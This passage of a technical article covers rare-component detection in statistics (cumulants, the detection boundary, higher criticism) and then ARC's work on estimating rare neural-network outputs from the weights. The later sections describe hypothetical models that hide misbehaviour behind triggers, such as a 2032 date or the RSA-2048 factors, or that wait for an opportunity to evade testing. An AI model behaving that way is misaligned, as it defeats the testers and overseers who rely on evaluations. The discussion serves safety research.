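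The decline may not appear until the sample is very large. In the example, the fifth-order ratio first rises to 2.4 at around 70 billion draws. It falls back to its starting value only near N = 10¹⁸, far more draws than most data sets contain.

When β is below 1/2, √N·ε grows and simple moments are enough, even for a component that moves towards the bulk. Cai and Wu note that the sample mean detects a component whose offset shrinks as N^(−a) if β is below 1/2 − a. If half of the rare draws lie on each side of the bulk, the odd orders cancel, and the sample variance detects the component only if β is below 1/2 − 2a.

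### Adding up the orders

Under the pure normal distribution, the Hermite averages of different orders are uncorrelated. The best weighted combination therefore has a squared signal-to-noise ratio equal to the sum of the separate squares:

Nε²·(r² + r⁴/2! + r⁶/3! + …) = Nε²·(exp(r²) − 1).

The terms are proportional to the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean r², so the largest is near order r². In the example, r² is 5.5 and the sum is 15.8, whose square root is 3.97. A laboratory that had to estimate the bulk's mean and variance could not use orders 1 and 2, but the square root would fall only to 3.8.

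The best combination is also a familiar statistic. With weights rⁿ/n!, the Hermite polynomials, starting from order 0, add up to

L(x) = exp(rx − r²/2),

which is the likelihood ratio, the density of the small component at x divided by that of the bulk. Adding up all the orders thus amounts to averaging L over the draws. According to *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries* (2019), cutting the likelihood ratio off at degree D gives the optimal test of that degree.

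The ratio of 3.97 overstates the separation because the sum of L is far from normally distributed. About half of the variance of L under the normal distribution comes from draws above 4.7, and a million bulk draws include only about one that large. The optimal test for a known ε and r sums log(1 − ε + ε·L(x)) instead, which limits the influence of a single extreme draw. It separates the two cases about as well as a normally distributed statistic with a ratio of 3.1. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it detects the component in roughly nine samples out of ten.

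Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2015), in *Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, show that if draws with L above 1/ε contribute a negligible part of the variance of L, both error probabilities fall roughly as exp(−S/8), where S is the sum of the squared ratios over orders. For normal distributions, this condition is ρ < β/3. The example, with ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.6, lies exactly at that limit.

### The detection boundary

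Since exp(r²) = N^(2ρ), the signal-to-noise ratio for all orders together is approximately

N^(1/2 − β + ρ).

If ρ is below β − 1/2, this tends to zero. The distribution of the whole sample then becomes indistinguishable from that of a normal sample, and every test fails, whether it uses cumulants or not. If ρ is above β − 1/2 the ratio grows, but this guarantees reliable detection only for β up to 3/4. The full boundary found by Ingster, as Donoho and Jin restate it, is

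ρ = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4

ρ = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1.

Above the boundary the optimal test detects the component reliably, and below it no test does.

The form changes because the draws that produce most of the variance of L are almost always missing from the sample once ρ exceeds 1/4. The average of L² over the bulk is exp(r²), and nearly all of it comes from values of x near 2r, where bulk draws are rare but L is very large. The expected number of bulk draws beyond 2r is about N^(1−4ρ), which grows with N when ρ is below 1/4 and tends to zero when ρ is above 1/4. In the second case, the sum over orders is dominated by draws that almost no sample contains, much as κ₈ determined the error of k₄ in samples without a rare draw.

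To get the correct boundary for these rarer components, we can ignore everything beyond √(2 ln N), the edge of the bulk. *Detection of Sparse Positive Dependence* (2018) applies the same cut-off to a related mixture problem. The useful draws are then the rare ones that reach the edge, and their expected number is about

N^(1 − β − (1 − √ρ)²).

The exponent is positive exactly when ρ is above (1 − √(1 − β))². For example, with β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.43, the number of rare draws that reach the edge shrinks as N^(−0.02), so no test detects the component reliably, even though the sum over orders gives a ratio that grows as N^0.03.

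The table converts the boundary into offsets for a million draws. The last column is for a simpler test that uses only the largest draw. Donoho and Jin show that this test needs ρ above (1 − √(1 − β))² at every β.

| β | Expected rare draws | Boundary ρ | Offset at the boundary | Offset needed by the largest draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 501 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | 251 | 0.10 | 1.66 | 1.93 |
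| 0.7 | 63 | 0.20 | 2.35 | 2.38 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.25 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.31 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.47 | 3.59 | 3.59 |

These offsets are only a rough guide, because the boundary describes the limit as the sample size goes to infinity. At β = 0.6, the example has twice the boundary strength, but the optimal test still misses the component in about one sample in ten.

A wider component is easier to detect. If it is centred on the bulk but has variance 1 + v, with v greater than 1, the signal-to-noise ratio eventually grows without limit as the even order increases, and the sum over orders is infinite. No cumulant of fixed order can detect the component for β above 1/2, because √N·ε tends to zero, but Cai and Wu show that reliable detection is possible for β below v/(1 + v). This limit is 3/4 for a component with twice the bulk's standard deviation. They also consider components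 whose offsets vary from draw to draw on the scale of √(2 ln N). The boundary then depends only on the largest possible offset, however unlikely, as long as its probability does not shrink with N.

### Higher criticism

The optimal test requires ε and r, which are rarely known. Choosing the values that maximise the likelihood fails because the maximised ratio tends to infinity even for pure normal samples. Ingster found a method that does not require them, but Donoho and Jin call it complex and closely tied to the normal model. Their own method, higher criticism, is much simpler.

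The idea goes back to John Tukey's lecture notes of 1976. In his story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 per cent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed dividing the difference between the observed and expected numbers by its standard deviation, which gives a score of −0.43 here. Donoho and Jin calculate this score at many significance levels and take the largest:

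1. For each draw, compute the p-value, the probability that a standard normal draw would be larger.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest.
3. For each i, compare the observed share i/N of p-values up to p₍ᵢ₎ with the expected share p₍ᵢ₎:

 √N·(i/N − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

4. Take the largest of these scores over the smaller half of the p-values.
5. Report a component if the result exceeds a critical value found by simulating normal samples.

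Each score is a count of the draws above a threshold, as in the earlier comparison with k₄, but the test tries every threshold. The next table gives the expected counts and scores for the example.

| Threshold | Expected from a pure normal sample | Extra due to the component | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 (r) | 9,370 | 123 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 65 | 1.76 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 31 | 2.06 |
| 4.1 | 20.7 | 10.1 | 2.22 |
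| 4.7 (2r) | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.07 |
| 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.74 |

Most rare draws lie near r, but so do thousands of bulk draws. Further out both kinds become scarce, the bulk draws much faster. To find the best threshold for large N, write it as √(2q ln N). Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected score at thresholds above r grows as N to the power

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √ρ)².

This is largest at √q = 2√ρ, which puts the threshold at 2r. The exponent is then ρ − (β − 1/2), the same as for all the cumulants together. If 2r is beyond the edge of the bulk, the best threshold is the edge, q = 1, and the exponent is 1 − β − (1 − √ρ)². Both exponents change sign at the detection boundary. At a million draws the logarithmic factors still matter, so the best threshold in the example is 4.1 instead of 4.7.

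Higher criticism can reach the boundary without being given ε or r because the thresholds it tests always include the best one. Testing so many thresholds weakens detection only slightly, because the largest score in pure normal samples grows as √(2 ln ln N), which is 2.3 for a million draws and 2.5 for ten billion, while the score due to a detectable component grows as a power of N.

Many standard methods do not reach the detection boundary. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails for all β above 1/2. It averages one fixed function of the draws, so the factor √N·ε makes its signal too small to detect, as it does for a fixed cumulant. The usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among reported findings, does no better here than a test based on the largest draw.

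### Weaknesses in finite samples

A power of N can grow very slowly. Donoho and Jin calculate that in one detectable case, with β = 1/2 and ρ = 0.05, the expected score at the threshold 2r rises from 1.64 for a million draws to 2.29 for ten billion, which is still below the typical largest score of a pure normal sample. In an easier case, with a million draws, a weight of 0.001 and an offset of 2.04, their simulated scores with and without the component are clearly separated. Combining all orders would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.9 there, twice that in the example above.

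Higher criticism has difficulty with this example. Its critical value for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is about 3.3 if the test leaves out the very smallest p-values. At the threshold of 4.1, the score exceeds 3.3 in about one sample in five. Checking other thresholds as well raises the chance of detection, but it remains well below that of the optimal test. If the threshold of 4.1 were known in advance, a test that counted only the observations above it could use a lower critical value and would detect the component about 65 per cent of the time.

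The smallest p-values need special treatment because the first score can be huge by chance. In normal samples it exceeds a large value t with probability of about 1/t². Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, give simulated critical values for 125,000 draws:

| False-alarm rate | All p-values | Only p-values above 1/N |
|---|---|---|
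| 5 per cent | 4.75 | 3.30 |
| 1 per cent | 9.92 | 3.99 |
| 0.1 per cent | 31.5 | 4.98 |

The restricted version is usually better for components that overlap the bulk, but it is a poor choice for the constructed mixture with a component at 10. If a sample of 10,000 draws contains one draw from that component, the smallest p-value is about 10⁻²³ and the unrestricted score is in the billions. The restricted version skips that draw's score and almost never detects it.

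Other statistics reach the same boundary and may perform better in limited samples. The Berk–Jones statistic compares the observed and expected counts using a likelihood ratio instead of a standardised difference. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) proves that an exact version also reaches the boundary without requiring ε or r. Guenther Walther's average likelihood ratio combines the evidence from all thresholds instead of using only the largest score. Ligo and colleagues cite his numerical finding that such alternatives can have much more power than higher criticism at a given sample size.

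A test can detect that rare draws are present without identifying them. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) distinguishes the detection boundary from a higher discovery boundary, above which some of the signals can be identified reliably. In the example, about 10 of the about 31 draws above 4.1 are rare, but one cannot tell which from their values alone.

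### When the bulk is not exactly standard normal

Higher criticism, like the cumulants, depends on knowing the distribution of the bulk. If the bulk had an excess kurtosis of only 0.05, a sample of a million would contain about ten extra draws above 4.1, as many as the small component adds, and the test would respond to both in the same way.

Gene data show how much this can matter. Donoho and Jin computed a score for each of 3,571 genes, comparing their activity in two types of leukaemia, and standardised the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher criticism statistic was 6.1. Under the normal model, the chance of such a high value without any real differences is about 1 in 20,000. When they instead estimated this chance by shuffling the data to remove any real differences and recalculating the statistic, it was about 1 in 100, which is still evidence of real differences but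 much weaker.

Correlated draws cause a similar problem, because the standard critical values are derived for independent draws. Peter Hall and Jiashun Jin proposed first transforming the data using the known or estimated correlations. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, instead derives the statistic's large-sample distribution for correlated normal scores whose dependence fades with distance. The result covers almost the full range of thresholds, enough to reach Ingster's boundary. Qiu also treats t-statistics, which arise when each score uses an estimated standard deviation. For these, the larger p-values must be left out, because the normal approximation there is not accurate enough for such a sensitive test.

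Qiu's analysis shows that leaving out the larger p-values slightly reduces the power to detect moderately rare components, while leaving out a wide range of the smallest p-values, as some earlier work did, severely reduces the power to detect very rare ones. The cut at 1/N excludes a much narrower range, and Qiu's lower limit exceeds 1/N only by a factor equal to a power of ln N.

The boundary is also useful in problems that look quite different. To test whether a noisy series contains any sudden change, *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection* (2026) reduces the problem to detecting a sparse normal mixture, for which higher criticism is optimal. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses the classical boundaries to study when an audit can detect that a language model has already seen some of its test questions.

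### Kurtosis on maps of the early universe

The fourth cumulant can still outperform higher criticism on realistic data. Jin, Starck and colleagues compared the two in *Cosmological non-Gaussian Signature Detection*, using simulated maps of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Simple theories predict that its temperature fluctuations are normally distributed. Cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space, would add a non-normal component.

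Their main model is a sum and not a mixture. Each coefficient in the analysis of a map is

√(1 − λ)·Z + √λ·W

where Z is standard normal, W comes from the strings, and λ is the strings' share of the variance. Cumulants add, so the excess kurtosis is λ² times that of W, and its signal-to-noise ratio is √(N/24)·λ² times the kurtosis of W. If λ shrinks as N^(−s), this grows for s below 1/4. The kurtosis test is asymptotically optimal if W has a finite eighth moment, the one that governs the variance of a fourth-moment estimate. If W has a power-law tail too heavy for that, the largest draw is the better test in very large samples.

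The simulated strings appeared to have such a tail. In the finest set of coefficients, the probability of values beyond x fell roughly as x^(−6.1), which implies an infinite eighth moment. In theory, the largest draw should therefore have been the better test, but kurtosis did better. The map had only 59,536 coefficients at this scale, and the excess kurtosis of W was 27. By the formula above, the kurtosis signal reaches 1.65 times its noise at λ = 0.035. The largest string coefficient was 17.5, so it would stand out from the normal noise only for λ above 0.072.

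A wavelet transform separates a map into coarser and finer detail. At the second scale of one such transform, the kurtosis test needed λ = 0.099 to detect strings with 95 per cent confidence, higher criticism needed 0.129, and the largest draw needed 0.165. At the finest scale, all three needed 0.015. Jin and colleagues explain that higher criticism and the largest draw are weak when the evidence lies in the middle of the distribution, as it does when every coefficient contains a little of W.

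In their 2014 review, however, Donoho and Jin report that higher criticism was more sensitive than kurtosis on real sky data from the WMAP satellite. It also identified an unusually cold spot in the southern sky, whereas kurtosis is a single number for the whole set of coefficients and doesn't give a location.

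## Neural network outputs with cumulants computed from the weights

Nobody could inspect the processes that produced the proton counts, stock returns and electron counts, but a neural network is a fixed formula, and its developer has every number in it. If its inputs follow a known distribution, that distribution and the formula fully determine the distribution of its output. One can then try to calculate the output's cumulants from the formula without running the network.

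### Failures too rare for testing

Developers test a network by running it on many inputs and looking for bad outputs. If a fraction ε of inputs cause bad outputs, a test on far fewer than 1/ε inputs will probably find none of them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) gives two reasons to care about such failures. A deployed system may process many more inputs than its developers used in training, so even a very improbable failure may occur. The inputs may also change after deployment, by accident or because someone is looking for inputs that trigger the failure, which can make a rare failure common.

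*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally unless its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. If they randomised enough details, such as the name of the president, a tiny share of the articles might be convincing. The testers would probably never see the failure, but a good estimate of its probability would show that it was possible.

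Wu and Hilton call this task low probability estimation. It starts with a network, a formally specified distribution of inputs and a precise definition of the bad output, and asks for the probability of that output when it is too small to estimate by random sampling. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, hopes to do this by analysing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. (These have nothing to do with the weight ε of a mixture component.)

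### Carrying cumulants through the layers

The centre's method is called cumulant propagation. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced it in 2022, in an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed it for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Wilson Wu is a different person from Gabriel Wu, Hilton's 2025 co-author.

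Each layer of an MLP takes a list of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, which makes each new number a weighted sum of the old ones. It then applies an activation function to each new number separately. Wu and colleagues mostly use the ReLU, max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is the width w.

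Describing a whole layer requires joint cumulants of several neurons as well as the cumulants of each one. The joint cumulant of two neurons is their covariance, and those of order 3 involve three neurons at a time. In a joint normal distribution, all of them are zero above order 2. Cumulant propagation keeps track of these quantities up to a maximum order K, which is a number here and not the function K(t):

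1. Start with the inputs. Wu and colleagues use independent standard normal inputs, each with variance 1. All their other cumulants are zero.
2. Update the cumulants for the matrix multiplication. This step is exact, because each cumulant of order k of the weighted sums is itself a sum of the old order-k cumulants, each multiplied by k weights.
3. Update them for the activation function. This step requires an approximation.
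4. Repeat for every layer and read off the mean of the output.

To estimate the probability of a bad event, one chooses a last activation function that equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is that probability.

With K = 2, the third step treats the inputs to the ReLU as jointly normal. If a neuron's input is standard normal, its output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, which follow from simple integrals. If two such neurons have a correlation of ρ before the ReLU, their covariance after it is

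0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + …

and the method keeps only the first term. In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two different neurons is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, so the second term is only 2 per cent of the first. But the correlation of a neuron with itself is 1, and the first term alone would give it a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. That error would not shrink in a wider network, so the method calculates variances separately.

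For larger K, the third step uses the Hermite polynomials from the detection problem, again with special treatment of cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this treatment and one other adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the width increased.

### Accuracy on random networks

The accuracy results are for untrained networks, whose weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2/w. Each neuron adds up many activations with random weights, so by the central limit theorem the sum is nearly normal. The output of a ReLU with standard normal input has a skewness of 1.64, while a randomly weighted sum of 256 such outputs typically has a skewness of about 0.025 if we treat the outputs as independent. A few low-order cumulants describe such a distribution well.

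For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the method can achieve a mean squared error that shrinks as w^(−K), so the typical error shrinks as w^(−K/2). In experiments, the error for ReLU networks shrank at the same rate at large widths. If the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high, the fastest version of the algorithm reaches that accuracy with fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width.

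At width 256, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method with K = 4 did worse than sampling. The measured errors are consistent with a mean squared error proportional to (depth/width)ᴷ, which the paper conjectures as an upper limit. Sampling error does not grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code is less competitive in running time.

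In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a contest to improve the method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the centre's algorithms "break down as the depth grows". *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary of the published entries, reports that the advantage of K = 3 over sampling fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. The best published entries used improved forms of sampling, but the contestants at the top of the leaderboard had not published their methods.

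Raising K does not always help either. According to the same summary, when one contestant used exact moments to calculate the final output, the result improved up to order 4 and then got worse. Wu and colleagues also found that a higher K can increase the error in narrow networks.

### A probability 100 times below 1/N

For their rare-event test, Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, which equals 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They ran cumulant propagation with K = 3 on 205 random networks and grouped the results by the true probability. The calculation took about as much compute as running N = 5,695 samples through the network.

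For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent. Counting threshold crossings in 5,695 samples would have a relative error of about 1,000 per cent, and reducing that to 30 per cent would take about 6.3 million samples. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For even smaller probabilities, no method was much more accurate than always estimating zero.

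Below 1/N, the methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

1. cumulant propagation
2. estimating the mean, variance and third cumulant from samples, then applying the same final step as cumulant propagation
3. estimating only the mean and variance from samples and assuming a normal distribution
4. always answering zero
5. counting threshold crossings in the sample.

The first two methods differ only in how they obtain the cumulants, so the gap between them comes from sampling error. A rough calculation shows why it matters so much. A small skewness γ raises the probability that a nearly normal variable lies more than a standard deviations above its mean by about

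γ(a² − 1)·φ(a)/6

where φ is the standard normal density. At a = 5, a skewness of 0.025 raises the probability by 52 per cent, so a method that assumes a normal distribution is well off. But with 5,695 draws, the k-statistic k₃ of a standard normal has a standard deviation of 0.032. An error of that size changes the estimated probability by 67 per cent, which is more than the correction itself.

### What the calculation can miss

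Computing cumulants from the network's weights involves no random draws, so the error floor of 1/√(Nε) does not apply. If the calculation were exact, a component with a mixture weight of 10⁻¹² would be no harder to measure than one with a mixture weight of 0.01.

The calculation is approximate because it drops terms at every activation function and nearly all cumulants above order K. Unlike sampling error, the resulting truncation error cannot be averaged out or estimated by repeating the calculation, which always gives the same answer for a given network.

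Wu and colleagues saw a possible effect of this when they trained a small network to imitate a larger one. Minimising a computed estimate of the mismatch worked slightly worse than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that errors from fresh samples partly cancel over many training steps, while a bias can persist. The method may also have done worse because it has good guarantees only for random networks, and a network stops being random once training starts.

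Suppose that an output has a bulk with standard deviation 1 and that each computed cumulant has an error of about δ. A small component then stands out only if its contribution, ε·Δᵏ, exceeds δ at some order k up to K. For Δ above 1, this requires an order above

ln(δ/ε)/ln Δ.

This is the earlier crossover formula, with the calculation's error replacing the bulk's cumulants. The table uses Δ = 10 and δ = 0.001.

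| Weight ε | Contribution at order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Lowest order at which it exceeds δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 4 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 6 |

With K = 3, the method would miss the last two components. Even in the fastest version, each additional order multiplies the number of operations by roughly the width, so going from K = 3 to K = 6 at width 256 would take about 17 million times as many operations. The table is also optimistic because it keeps the error at 0.001 at higher orders.

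A component can also clearly affect the cumulants and still contribute almost nothing to the estimated probability. For the constructed mixture with ε = 0.0001 and Δ = 10, the true probability of a value above 6 is 10⁻⁴. Using the exact first three cumulants, the normal approximation with the skewness correction above gives about 5 × 10⁻⁹, 19,000 times too low. Adding the corresponding correction for the exact fourth cumulant raises the estimate only to 6 × 10⁻⁸.

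Many distributions have these low-order cumulants, and the approximation yields a slightly skewed normal one. Fitting a two-component mixture to the same cumulants would find the component, but one would have to suspect a separate component to choose that fit.

The rare events in the random networks were an easier case, because an output above 3 was in the tail of a single, nearly normal distribution, and the middle of such a distribution gives good information about its tail. Nobody had planted a second group of inputs with a different output. The test is therefore strong evidence that computed cumulants can beat sampled ones, but it only weakly supports the idea that the method would find a hidden trigger.

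Training can create structure that a low K misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that in a trained network "specific higher-order deviations can become much more important". For example, suppose three neurons are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a fourth always equals their product. Then exactly three of the four can never equal 1, while independence would give this a probability of one in four. But any three of the neurons are independent, so all joint cumulants up to order 3 are the same as for four independent neurons, and the first to differ is the order-4 joint cumulant of all four.

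The centre suspects that the algorithm will need some kind of "advice", updated at each training step, about which high-order cumulants to track. This approach is still a plan. According to the centre's contest announcement, good estimates from the weights are hard to obtain for trained networks, even tiny ones.

### An earlier test on small language models

Wu and Hilton had already tried low probability estimation on trained networks, though not with cumulant propagation. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The rare event was one particular token receiving the highest logit.

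The inputs were random sequences from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each distribution and model, Wu and Hilton selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times on average in that sample, so the estimate of its true probability has a relative standard error of about 48 per cent.

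They compared two ways of extrapolating a fitted distribution with two forms of importance sampling:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fit | Fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than a constant guess |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits the model's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs | Clearly better than the normal fit |
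| Importance sampling (two versions) | Samples inputs that make the target more likely, then reweights them | Best overall |

A constant guess replaces naive sampling here, because a sample of 65,536 almost never contains a token this rare. Hilton explains that the normal fit did poorly because the middle of the distribution did not predict the tails well.

The quadratic method turns 65,536 internal states into about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁹. Sorting keeps the computation manageable. But the combinations are realistic only if the two parts being combined are independent, and they can be uncorrelated without being independent.

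Importance sampling avoids the usual error floor because the event is no longer rare among the inputs it draws. But it has to find some inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating all outputs as equally likely. A method that uses the model's internal structure could in principle handle such a case.

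### Steering towards rare outputs

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking of methods on this benchmark depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while the quadratic method tends to give overestimates.

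Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. It starts with many internal states drawn from a fitted distribution and discards those in which the target token is furthest from having the highest score. It then copies the remaining states, changes the copies at random, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If half of the states remained after each round, 30 rounds would reach a probability of about one in a billion.

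This method beat or roughly tied with the others when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The quadratic method did better under scores that penalise underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to a fitted distribution with the wrong tails. Their method does not need a rare draw to appear in the sample, but its accuracy depends on a model of the region where few draws fall.

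Other work estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, when the randomness comes from sampling the output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model modified to give harmful answers more often, then reweights the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes another method and reports that earlier steering work needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling at probabilities around 10⁻⁴. If the modified model almost never produces one kind of harmful answer that the original gives, that kind will usually be missing from the sample and the estimate will be too low, as with k₄ in a sample without a rare draw.

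### Is the general task feasible?

A former researcher at the centre argues in the essay *Low Probability Estimation* that the task is "extremely hard, potentially impossible". One of the researcher's criticisms is that the centre's method had performed worse than importance sampling on small transformers. Later results for random networks partly answer this criticism, since they include a case where calculation from the weights clearly beats sampling at low probabilities. They do not address the essay's harder examples, which concern trained models.

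One of these examples is the probability that a chatbot, prompted with ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". The essay's author sees no way to estimate this reliably, because a response could reach those words in so many unlikely ways. If the chatbot can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

As another example, suppose a model fails only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The weights may contain no information about which case is closer to the truth, because the correlation depends on the prompts people write.

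According to the essay, the centre usually replies that its estimates only need to be as accurate as the information encoded in the model allows, not accurate in an absolute sense. If the weights encode a correlation between unkind and untrue prompts, the method should find it. If they don't, the centre considers it acceptable for the method to miss the correlation. This is a reasonable standard for catching a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity, since such a model needs some way to recognise the opportunity. It is less useful for predicting accidental failures, whose frequency the model may not represent.

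The essay's author also objects that the standard is unclear, and writes that a year at the centre was not enough to understand what it means for the training process to "know" a probability. If it means a probability that the model uses in its own planning, the task becomes extracting a belief from the model. The author regards that as a different unsolved problem, which carrying distributions through a network does little to solve.

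Another objection comes from Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Any distribution that testers could write down would give the correct factors such a tiny probability that even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. According to the essay, the centre accepts this problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods. Hilton suggests that testers might define a distribution by a condition, such as that an input's hash starts with a long string of zeros, without being able to produce any input that meets it. An algorithm that worked with such conditions could in principle account for the correct factors before anyone had found them.
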